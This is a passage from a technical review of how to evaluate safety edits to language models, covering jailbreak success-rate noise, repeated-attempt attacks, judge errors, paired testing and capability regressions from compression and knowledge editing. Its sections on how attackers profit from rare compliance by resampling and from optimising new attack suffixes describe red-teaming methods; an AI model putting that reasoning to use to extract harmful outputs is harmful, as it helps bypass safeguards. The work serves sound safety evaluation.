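|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

These rates depend on how many responses Larsen sampled per prompt, because each extra response gives the prompt another chance to flip. This is partly why the last column is the highest. Many of the flips are also fairly minor. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, but only 11.4% did when he counted partial compliance as refusal, and 17.8% when he counted it as compliance.

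For Llama 3.1, Larsen also checked how often a single response has the same label as the majority of the five responses at that temperature, this time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The two agreed for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The single response is one of the five, so agreement with five fresh responses would be somewhat lower. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a 10% error rate for individual prompts shifts the ASR by less than 10 points.

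Some of the flips at temperature 0 come from the judge, Claude. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text under all five seeds for 154 prompts, but Claude labelled those identical texts inconsistently for nine of them. For Llama 3.1 this happened with only one of 643 prompts. Larsen ran Claude at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. The judge accounts for at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips, and possibly more, because this check only works where all five texts match.

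The instability is concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label, and 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The exact percentages need checking, because those for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply 132 unstable prompts, more than the paper's total for any model. But the pattern is plausible, since developers disagree about whether reproducing a song lyric is harmful. A safety edit could lower the ASR noticeably just by producing responses to these requests that are consistently labelled safe, so it makes sense to report copyright requests separately.

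Temperature can also change the size of an edit's measured gain. In the earlier example with two possible openings, suppose the compliant one leads by 0.5 points before the edit and the refusal leads by 0.5 afterwards. The chance of a compliant opening then falls from 100% to 0% at temperature 0, but only from 62% to 38% at temperature 1. If instead the refusal already leads by 2 points and the edit raises its lead to 4, that chance stays at 0% at temperature 0 but falls from 12% to 2% at temperature 1.

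It is hard to predict whether a higher temperature will raise a given model's ASR. Larsen found that full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, averaging 3.0%, perhaps because the text was less coherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 in fine-tuned models. The higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness score of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. A developer therefore needs results at the temperatures used in deployment.

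### The risk from repeated attempts

An attacker can send the same request many times and needs only one harmful answer. If each try succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

A prompt that succeeds 2% of the time has a $1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. A test with one response per prompt would record a refusal 98% of the time, and even a test with 20 responses would show no success 67% of the time.

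The ASR alone doesn't measure this risk. A model with an ASR of 2% on 400 prompts might always fulfil eight of them and never fulfil the others, so 50 tries per prompt would still break only 2% of the prompts. Or it might fulfil every prompt 2% of the time, so 50 tries per prompt would break about 64% of them. Sampling one response per prompt can't distinguish these two cases. A safety edit that turns certain compliance into rare compliance would therefore look almost perfect, although an attacker who kept trying would still succeed.

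Larsen estimated that an attacker would need a median of two tries across the 454 combinations of prompt and model that had produced at least one full compliance. He takes this as evidence that attackers can exploit prompts that a model usually refuses, but an expected wait of two tries means that the model complies about half the time. The estimate also leaves out most prompts with a 2% success rate, since 20 responses would usually include no success, so it is weak evidence about the rare failures that may remain after an edit.

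These calculations assume that the attacker's tries are independent and the model's output is somewhat random. At temperature 0 the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so repeating a request helps the attacker little. This protection is lost when users can set the temperature, as anyone who downloads the weights can.

### Training seeds

Fraser and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training seeds, although they studied fine-tuning that weakens safety. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two collections of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, with all safety-related questions removed. They used LoRA for five epochs and repeated each run with five seeds. A classifier judged whether the models fulfilled the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

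Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. With 440 prompts, random decoding adds a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five runs that differed only in decoding would typically span under 5 points. Much of the 9-point range therefore probably comes from training, although some of it will be luck because it is the largest of many ranges.

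Fraser and colleagues also tested single models five times at temperature 0.7. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so developers shouldn't assume that an edited model is as predictable as the unedited one. When asked for abuse of Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. The researchers suggest that reviewers sometimes prefer five runs of one model to single runs of five models.

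Some 2026 papers on full safety training do repeat training with different seeds. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, uses three seeds on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its main safety advantages over a rival method are 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds. The differences between the two methods in answering harmless requests and following instructions are within the noise. All its other tables, including those for two other models, show single runs.

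*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also trains three versions of each model and runs each attack once on each version. The paper attributes the spread in results to training rather than to randomness in the attack. But several of its attacks search for a new jailbreak against each model, so two runs of the same attack on the same model could also differ. The spread should therefore include both sources of variation, and separating them would require running each attack several times on each trained model.

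Three seeds also give only a rough idea of the spread. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be about half to six times the measured one. With five seeds, the range is still 0.6 to 2.9 times. Gains as large as those in *DACE* are clear despite this uncertainty, but a gap of one or two points between methods may not be.

The largest experiment suggests that changing the training seed affects how often a model fails more than it affects which prompts the model fails on. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, each with two seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. They sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts at temperature 1. For two models trained from the same base, non-refusal rates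 on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 when the base models came from separate pre-training runs on the same data.

The order of the examples still explained about 19% of the differences in overall failure rate between models, with an interval from 11% to 37%. It also affected which of 91 jailbreak templates was most effective against a model. The most effective template stayed the same in 67% of pairs after retraining with another seed, but in only 27% after another pre-training run. So an edit that blocks the most effective jailbreak for one base model may leave another model open to a different jailbreak, even if both learned from the same data. These models are small and had full safety training, so the percentages may not carry over to small edits of larger models.

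### Repeating the selection

Chu and colleagues selected heads and neurons using five random subsamples, each containing 80% of their 51 prompt pairs, and found similar components each time. Some similarity was inevitable because any two subsamples shared about four fifths of their pairs, and the paper doesn't report the safety of models edited separately for each subsample. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* likewise describes its safety neurons as consistent across trials, but this is a finding about the neurons, not the safety gain.

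Orgad and colleagues measured the safety of each edit across types of harm, and their results suggest that the gain doesn't depend on one favorable set of prompts. Using several datasets that cover the same types of harm would test this more directly.

### Disagreement between judges

Larsen's two judges both labelled about 35,000 responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They agreed on 89.1% of them, mostly clear refusals. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judge labelled 5.6% of the responses as full compliance and Claude labelled 8.3%, so the choice of judge alone could raise the ASR by about half. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the share of prompts with a flip fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

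A judge with constant errors would still distort the gain from an edit. If it misses a share $m$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, then a true ASR of $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{measured}}=(1-m)\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

If $m=10\%$ and $f=5\%$, a true ASR of 40% before the edit is measured as 39%, but a true ASR of 2% afterwards is measured as 6.7%. When almost all responses are safe, even a low false-alarm rate can account for most of the measured ASR. If the edit makes the text so odd that $f$ rises to 15%, the measured ASR after the edit becomes 16.5%, and a true gain of 38 points is measured as 22.5 points.

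Chu and colleagues have some evidence of this. A person labelled 100 responses without knowing which model had written each one, and Llama Guard and Claude scored the same 100.

| Judge | Safe before the edit (%) | Safe after the edit (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 68 | 94 | 26 |
| Llama Guard | 63 | 78 | 15 |
| Claude | 70 | 96 | 26 |

All three judges found a gain, but Llama Guard's safety rating was 5 points below the human's before the edit and 16 points below afterwards. The sample is small and had only one annotator. The human's instructions also counted incoherent text as safe, so the human's 94% may include responses in which the edited model neither refused nor wrote anything useful. In a larger test on Qwen2.5, however, Llama Guard found a larger gain than Claude did, 40 points compared with 27.

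Incoherent text is a likely cause of such errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on multiple-choice science questions, and it began answering harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, though a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The model's measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in the paper's main comparison. The researchers recommend measuring the perplexity of responses along with their safety, so that readers can see when a model has stopped writing sensibly.

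Keyword rules fail differently. Chu and colleagues use one as an extra check, and it counts a response as safe if it contains "However" or "Instead", words that could easily appear in detailed harmful instructions. Agreement between such a rule and a classifier is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### A paired before-and-after test

The most efficient way to measure the gain is to give the unedited and edited models the same prompts and compare them prompt by prompt. The prompts should be ones the developer didn't use to select weights or choose the strength of the edit. Both models also need the same system prompt, chat format, length limit, temperatures and list of seeds.

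For each prompt $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of the edited model's responses that are harmful minus the same share for the unedited model. The estimated effect and its standard error are

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i,\qquad \text{SE}(\bar d)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. Suppose that 40 of 400 prompts succeed before the edit, with one response each. The edit fixes 20 of them but breaks four that were safe, leaving 24 successes. The ASR falls by 4 points with a standard error of 1.2. Treating the two tests as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.9, which would make the same result only barely distinguishable from chance. The pairing also identifies the four prompts that got worse, and the developer can read those responses.

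Some of these changes would happen without any edit. To find out how many, the developer can run the unedited model again with different seeds and count the prompts whose results change. Using the same seeds for both models makes the test easier to reproduce but removes little of the randomness, because once the two responses differ by a single token, the later random draws apply to different text.

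A reasonable test might use 400 prompts, temperatures 0 and 1, and five seeds at each temperature. More prompts reduce the error in the average ASR, and more responses per prompt help to find rare failures. The most harmful requests would justify sampling 50 or more responses each, at the highest temperature available to users. Even if no attack succeeds in 50 responses, the true success rate for that prompt could still be as high as about 6%.

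Fixed jailbreak prompts favour the edited model if they were optimised against the unedited one. Chu and colleagues measured a safety rate of 95.0% for their edited Mistral model in the five-seed test, which apparently reused existing attack suffixes. The rate was only 62% when they optimised new suffixes against the edited weights. That drop is many times larger than the spread between seeds. The developer should therefore also compare the models by running the attack from scratch against each one with the same computing budget, and should repeat each attack because the search is partly random.

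To support a claim about the method, the developer could select weights with three separate datasets and train each selection with three seeds. Testing the nine edited models and the unedited one in this way takes 40,000 responses, fewer than Larsen generated. The developer should report the gain for each of the nine, since generating more responses from one model can't show how much the gain varies between models. Adding the random-selection control, with nine matched models, would take another 36,000 responses.

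Two judges from different model families should then score every response without knowing which model wrote it. People should label a random sample of responses from before the edit and another from after it, with incoherent text as a separate category. The developer can then use these labels to estimate $m$ and $f$ for each model instead of assuming that the judge's errors cancel.

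## Testing whether known capabilities held

A safety gain may not be worth having if the edit makes the model worse at ordinary work. Developers usually check for this by comparing the average scores of the unedited and edited models on benchmarks such as MMLU or GSM8K. If the averages are close, they report that the model kept its capabilities. But an average can stay the same while many individual answers change, and a benchmark can have too few questions to support the claim.

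### Answer flips

An answer flip is a benchmark question that goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between the unedited and the edited model. If the edited model loses $L$ right answers and gains $G$ new ones on a benchmark of $N$ questions, then

$$\text{net change}=\frac{G-L}{N},\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{G+L}{N}.$$

Suppose the unedited model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the edited model loses 70 of those answers and gains 70 others. The net change is zero, but 140 answers flipped, so the flip rate is 14%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after updates, also reports the share of initially right answers that a model lost. In this example that is 70 of 600, or 11.7%. Neither the flip rate nor the lost share can be calculated from the two models' average scores alone.

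The flip rate comes from research on compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing their weights with fewer bits (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original models', but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When they pruned a Llama 2 model with Wanda, accuracy barely changed, but the flip rate rose steadily as they removed more weights.

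About as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that a small disturbance mostly changes answers where the model's top two options were nearly tied, and such near-ties are more common among wrong answers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong ones. If the new choices were random, about 18 of those 53 would become right. In practice more do, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

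This explanation also means that a model can lose a correct answer without losing an ability. If it guesses blindly at a four-option question before and after a change, it has a 19% chance of going from right to wrong and the same chance of going from wrong to right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore subtracts the flips expected from guessing. Still, Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored by GPT-4, so the flips weren't all harmless.

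### Compressed models with unchanged scores

The largest count of answer flips comes from Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. He collected public records of individual answers for 1,707 comparisons, each of which pits a compressed model against its original on one task. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate was 12.0% and the median net change was 2.2 points, so individual answers changed about five times as much as the average did. (The median of the ratios for single comparisons is lower, at 3.85.)

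Accuracy was the same before and after compression in 145 comparisons, but individual answers differed in 128 of them. The median flip rate among the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 geography answers changed from right to wrong and 34 others changed from wrong to right, so the model's score stayed the same even though about a third of its results changed.

The records come from two sources, which differ a good deal.

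| | Community compressions of 2023-era models | Red Hat's compressions of Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change, either direction | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Detectably different from the original | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Equivalent to the original within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |

Most comparisons in both groups fall into neither of the last two rows because the test was too small to find a difference or rule one out.

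The factor of five depends on the number of questions in the test. If 12% of answers flip in random directions, a test of 200 questions will typically show a net change of about 1.7 points, a seventh of the flip rate. With 2,000 questions, the net change would typically be about 0.5 points, less than a twentieth of the flip rate. About three quarters of Singh's comparisons are from MMLU, which he splits into its 57 subjects, so many of the tests are short. Short tests also make exact ties more likely.

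The same problem affects another of his results. When he compared two compressed versions of the same model with each other, the flip rate was typically 12.7 times the net change. He attributes the higher ratio to the versions being more alike, which may be true, but these tests had 1,000 or 14,042 questions, which would raise the ratio anyway.

Singh, who worked alone, checked his results by rewriting the analysis from scratch. The numbers matched, but he found that faulty code had left out 552 comparisons. He added them after seeing the first results and published both versions.

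### Whether safety edits behave the same way

All of this evidence concerns compression. It would apply to a safety edit only if the edit affected capability questions in much the same way, raising and lowering the probabilities of answers without a consistent direction. That is plausible for questions unrelated to safety, but there are reasons to doubt it in general. Compression usually changes most of the weights slightly and is meant to preserve behaviour, whereas a safety edit changes a few weights, sometimes by a lot, to change behaviour. Deleting weights resembles pruning, but pruning removes the weights that matter least, while Orgad and colleagues deleted weights because they mattered to harmful answers.

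If an edited model starts refusing biology questions, for example, nearly all the resulting flips will be from right to wrong. They won't cancel out, so the average will fall by the full amount. The average would then be more informative about a safety edit than about compression.

A capability test can reveal refusals only if it lets the model refuse. Evaluation software often scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and taking the most likely one as its answer. Singh scored MMLU this way. A model that would refuse the same question in conversation can still get full marks, so a developer worried about refusals should have the model write out its answers.

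The published capability results for SN-Tune, SET, NeST and the deletion edits are mostly before-and-after scores, which don't reveal the flip rate. Research on editing facts shows why this matters. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concludes that its edits caused no observable loss of general capability, partly because a six-task average stayed within 0.5 points of the original on one model and 1.8 points on another. A six-task average can fall by 1.8 points because one task lost nearly 11 and the others didn't change. (The paper does print the six scores, so readers can check.)

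Testing accuracy on every task may still miss some damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports that repeated fact edits damaged this ability in models whose accuracy held. The paper's error measure rose by 0.107 after gentle LoRA edits to a Qwen model, compared with 0.005 in a matched control, and a Mistral model showed a similar gap.

### Failing to find a difference

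A common way to compare an edited model with the original is to test whether it is significantly worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test that uses only the questions that flipped. If the models are equally good, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses should behave like the number of heads in $L+G$ fair coin tosses. A small p-value means that so many losses would be unlikely if the models were equally good.

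Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, the edited model gets 75 wrong that the original got right, and 65 right that the original got wrong. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of at least 75 losses among the 140 changed answers would be about 22%, so the loss is not statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the net change runs from −2.9 to +0.9 percentage points. Because the result is compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 3 points, a developer who reported that capability was unchanged would be claiming too much.

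A model can also show a statistically significant loss that is small enough to count as no meaningful change. When Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with parts of its attention computation in 8-bit precision, its accuracy on 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points. The loss was highly statistically significant, with a 90% interval from about 0.5 to 1.1 points. If a developer had decided beforehand that losses under 2 points didn't matter, this model would count as equivalent to the original even though it was almost certainly a little worse.

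An equivalence margin is the largest difference that will still count as no meaningful change, and it has to be fixed before the test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST). If $\Delta$ is the true change in accuracy and $m$ is the margin, the null hypothesis is $\Delta\le-m$ in one test and $\Delta\ge m$ in the other. The models count as equivalent only if both tests reject their null hypotheses. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ to lie between $-m$ and $m$.

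### How many questions the test needs

If the edit makes no real difference to accuracy, the number of questions needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2})\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2 .$$

Here $p_d$ is the flip rate and $m$ is the margin, both as fractions. $\alpha$ is the chance of wrongly passing one of the tests when the true change is exactly at its margin, and the power, $1-\beta$, is the chance of correctly declaring equivalence. $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. For $\alpha=5\%$ and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 1.282. The square root appears because each question contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the net change. If these contributions average zero, their variance is the share that aren't zero, which is the flip rate.

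At a margin of 2 points and a flip rate of 14%, the formula gives $(2.926)^2\times0.14/0.02^2\approx2{,}998$ questions. Singh gives 2,164 for the same case because he uses $z_{1-\beta}=0.842$ instead of $z_{1-\beta/2}$. With 2,164 questions, each of the two tests has a 20% chance of failing. They can't both fail at this sample size, so the chance of passing both is 60%, not the 80% he states. The formula in Lakens's paper uses $\beta/2$ to account for the chance of failing either test.

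Singh's number is right if a developer only wants to show that accuracy hasn't fallen by more than 2 points. That takes just one of the tests, and 2,164 questions give it 80% power. This is often enough for a safety edit, since few people would object if the edit also improved arithmetic. The table gives both requirements.

| Flip rate | To rule out a loss of 2 points | To show equivalence within 2 points |
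|---|---|---|
| 5% | 773 | 1,071 |
| 10% | 1,546 | 2,141 |
| 14% | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| 20% | 3,092 | 4,282 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which is enough to rule out a 2-point loss only if at most about 8.5% of answers flip. Showing equivalence, meaning a change of less than 2 points in either direction, is possible with that many questions only if at most about 6.2% flip. In Singh's 24 comparisons on GSM8K, the median flip rate was 7.7%, and a quarter were above about 20%. A developer may therefore have to accept a wider margin on GSM8K or add questions from a similar source. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

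These numbers assume that the edit truly changes nothing on average. If it causes a real loss of $\delta$, the distance between the truth and the margin shrinks from $m$ to $m-\delta$, and the requirement becomes roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,p_d}{(m-\delta)^2}.$$

(This uses $z_{1-\beta}$ because only the nearer margin is likely to cause a failure.) With a true loss of 1 point, a margin of 2 points and 14% flips, the developer needs about 8,700 questions. With the original 2,998, the edit would have only about a 43% chance of passing. A true loss of 1.5 points raises the requirement to about 35,000, more than twice the 14,042 questions in MMLU. A developer who expects a small loss should account for it when choosing the number of questions, or an acceptable edit will probably fail the test.

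Evaluators also need an estimate of the flip rate. Singh gives typical rates for eleven benchmarks, including 14.0% for MMLU and 4.8% for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. He concludes that MMLU needs more questions because its answers flip more, even though GPQA is harder. But judging by the number of comparisons per benchmark, all his MMLU results come from the older community compressions and all his GPQA results from Red Hat's gentler ones. The benchmarks may therefore differ much less than these figures suggest, and neither figure comes from a safety edit.

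Measuring the flip rate in a pilot run of the edited model is safer. If 42 of 300 questions flip, the true rate is probably between 10% and 18%, and a careful developer would plan for 18%.

### Scoring artefacts and the noise floor

Some flips come from how the scoring software reads an answer. Singh ran an uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K and scored the same responses with two rules for extracting the final number. The strict rule gave a score of 0.232, and the flexible rule gave 0.566. The strict rule rejected 617 of 1,000 responses, often because the model put a dollar sign before its answer.

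Prompt format also affects benchmark results. When Singh removed the chat formatting from 400 MMLU questions, the same model's score rose by 4.5 points and 21% of its answers flipped, about as many as compression flipped. These results come from one small model, but the shifts are large enough to hide the changes a developer is trying to measure.

Safety edits could easily cause this kind of error because they often change how a model writes. The Qwen models that Orgad and colleagues edited began apologizing before answering finance questions. If an edited model gives the right number in a new format, a strict scoring rule will mark it wrong, and the capability will appear lost. An edit can also make answers easier to extract, which might explain some of the surprising gain in arithmetic after SN-Tune. A developer can check by scoring the saved responses from the original and edited models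 with a second rule and reading a sample of the answers that changed between correct and incorrect.

Other flips happen even when the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues ran the unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model twice with the same command, and 1.31% of the results flipped. Running it on one graphics processor instead of eight, on older hardware or with different software flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. They trace these flips to rounding errors. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.15 points, although accuracy on one benchmark changed by more than half a point.

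The noise floor is the flip rate an edit would show even if it did nothing. A developer can measure it by running the unedited model twice on the same hardware and software that will run the edited one. If the edited model flips 1.5% of answers and the floor is 1.3%, there is little sign that the edit affected that benchmark. If the edited model flips 10%, nearly all the change comes from the edit.

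Random sampling makes many more answers change between runs, even when the model is unedited. At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of the same model's answers flipped between runs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits flipped about as many. Capability tests should therefore use temperature zero or average several responses to each question.

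Kübler and colleagues object to using the flip rate alone as a sign of damage. One 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, while the version that lost 0.79 points flipped 9.0%. Their objection is fair if the developer wants to know whether the model got worse on average. But the developer still needs the flip rate to work out the sample size, and measuring it also produces a list of changed answers to read.

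They also suggest saving time by dropping questions whose results never change under sampling. On MMLU-Pro, 5,604 questions had the same result in all ten runs at temperature 0.3. Dropping these makes sense when testing compression, which mostly flips uncertain answers, but would be a mistake when testing a safety edit. If the unedited model answered a question correctly all ten times and the edited model gets it wrong, that is much stronger evidence of a regression than a flip on a question the unedited model was unsure about.

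### What a capability report should contain

Singh proposes that anyone claiming equivalence should report a margin, the result of the paired test, the flip rate alongside the net change, the required sample size and the result for every question. He checked 16 published claims about compressed models. None came with a margin stated in advance or with individual results for the tasks behind the claim, although such files take up only a few megabytes.

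A safety edit needs a few more entries. The table shows what a report on one benchmark might contain, with invented numbers.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Margin, fixed before the test | 2 points |
| Test | 6,000 MMLU questions with written answers, temperature 0 |
| Accuracy before and after | 64.0% → 63.2% |
| Answers lost and gained | 324 and 276 (10% flipped) |
| Net change, with 90% interval | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.1) |
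| Result | Equivalent within the margin, but probably slightly worse |
| Flips between two runs of the unedited model | 1.3% |
| Causes of the 324 lost answers | 269 wrong, 40 refused, 15 unreadable |

The report should also give the exact prompt format and the rule for extracting answers, list each benchmark separately, and cover the same edited model that produced the safety result. If the developer wants to claim equivalence on all the benchmarks, each test needs more than 80% power, because with five unrelated benchmarks at 80%, a harmless edit has only about a 33% chance of passing every test.

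The causes of the lost answers can matter more than whether the model passed the test. In the example, the 40 refusals lowered the score by 0.7 points, nearly the whole net loss. A developer who read them might find that they were all about infectious disease, and would then have a specific regression to fix even though the model had passed.

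## Looking for regressions on behaviour no one tested

Benchmarks show losses only on the behaviour they cover. To find other losses, a developer has to work out what else the edit might have affected and check it.

A narrow edit can affect behaviour it wasn't meant to change in at least three ways. The edited weights may also contribute to other behaviour. Training may teach the model something broader than the examples it was trained on. Or the edit may make the model more likely to refuse requests on any subject.

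### Weights that do other work

Li and Kim estimate that about 70% of a Llama 2 model's neurons serve both safety and ordinary tasks, which suggests that most edits will touch shared weights. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence, though its training had the opposite aim to a safety edit. It trained models to stop refusing in one area, such as cybersecurity, and then measured refusals in seven areas. Refusals also fell in areas unrelated to the training, such as bias. The most vulnerable areas were those whose representations in the model's early layers were most similar to the target area's.

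Zhao and colleagues found a much cleaner separation. When they switched off the safety neurons in Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 19.0% to 82.8%, while average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K fell from 70.6% to 67.6%. When they switched off the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy fell to 68.4%, only 0.8 points higher than without the safety neurons. The gap was also 0.8 points on a Llama 2 model, and 1.2 on a Mistral model. This is fairly good evidence that exam knowledge and arithmetic don't depend much on the safety neurons. We can infer little from it about other behaviour, such as willingness to discuss medication.

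### The record of knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes single facts stored in a model's weights, such as who runs a company. It has the longest record of side effects of any kind of small edit. Researchers usually test whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to a few unrelated questions stay the same, which they call locality.

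In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including arithmetic, summarization and dialogue. One method, KN, works much like a safety edit in that it finds the neurons that contribute most to a fact and changes them. A single KN edit changed under 1% of the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model but reduced its scores to nearly zero on every task. With the other methods, the damage generally grew with the number of facts edited.

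Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single edit could also badly damage a model with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix. In GPT-2-XL, changing the maker of a product from Apple to Microsoft raised perplexity to 6,275. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, was 54.6%, close to guessing. Yet this edit had a perfect locality score. Selecting by locality would therefore have favoured it over a much less damaging edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto. That edit had a locality score of zero, but left perplexity at 68 and PIQA accuracy at 70.8%.

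*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced much of this damage to an inconsistency in ROME's code. Correcting it lowered the worst perplexity among one group of collapsed models from about 26,000 to 71. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) also fixed the method, but performance still declined as edits accumulated. The ROME collapses are therefore weak evidence against single edits in general, but the damage from many edits seems harder to avoid.

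Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, measured how many edits a model could take. Most editing methods preserved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's abilities for fewer than 20 edits, and a few did so for hundreds. After 10,000 edits, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

They also compared models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Larger models lost less with ROME, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers. Their conclusion that larger models have fewer side effects is therefore too broad. Li, Liu and colleagues also report that editing weakened safety, but they measured this with multiple-choice questions about misconceptions and a test of recognising toxic statements, neither of which shows whether a model refuses harmful requests.

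Later work has raised the number of edits a model can tolerate, but there is still a limit. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should not affect unrelated knowledge. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities after 100 edits to medical facts, while Llama models edited with MEMIT scored zero on TriviaQA and GSM8K. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) changed thousands of facts at once and found substantial losses with both AlphaEdit and MEMIT.

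In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. After 10 edits, its average accuracy on reasoning tests had fallen by 2.7 points with ROME and 8.4 points with RECT, a method that Gu and colleagues designed to reduce side effects. After 100 edits, accuracy was close to zero with both methods. AlphaEdit caused little loss even after 100 edits.

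AlphaEdit can fail too. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to chance accuracy on MMLU. Two of the other four combinations of method and model also fell to chance. The edited facts were still in place every time, so the models would have passed the usual tests of editing.

### A loss that accuracy doesn't show

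The same paper contains the closest thing to a proven hidden regression. It measured how well a model decides whether to trust its own memory or a document that contradicts it, using only facts that no edit had touched. After 1,000 gentle LoRA edits, the Qwen model's MMLU score was 62.75%, exactly as before. But when a search system supplied it with correct, outdated and misleading documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. (The MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test of only 400 questions. A modest loss could have gone unnoticed.)

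General damage doesn't seem to explain this. MEMIT left MMLU at 60.5%, yet it harmed the model's judgement of documents slightly more than random noise that cut MMLU to 37.25%. MEMIT changed five layers, and none of the five changes had much effect alone, so a developer who checked one layer at a time would have missed the harm.

Ren and colleagues offer a theory of how a local change could spread. A model's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the vectors by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the relative disturbance is

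$$R_k=\frac{|c_k|}{s_k},$$

where $s_k$ is the typical size of the variation in that direction before the edit. A shift of 0.01 is a 1% disturbance where vectors typically vary by 1, but ten times the normal variation where they vary by 0.001. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single edit often pushed $R_k$ above 1 in many directions.

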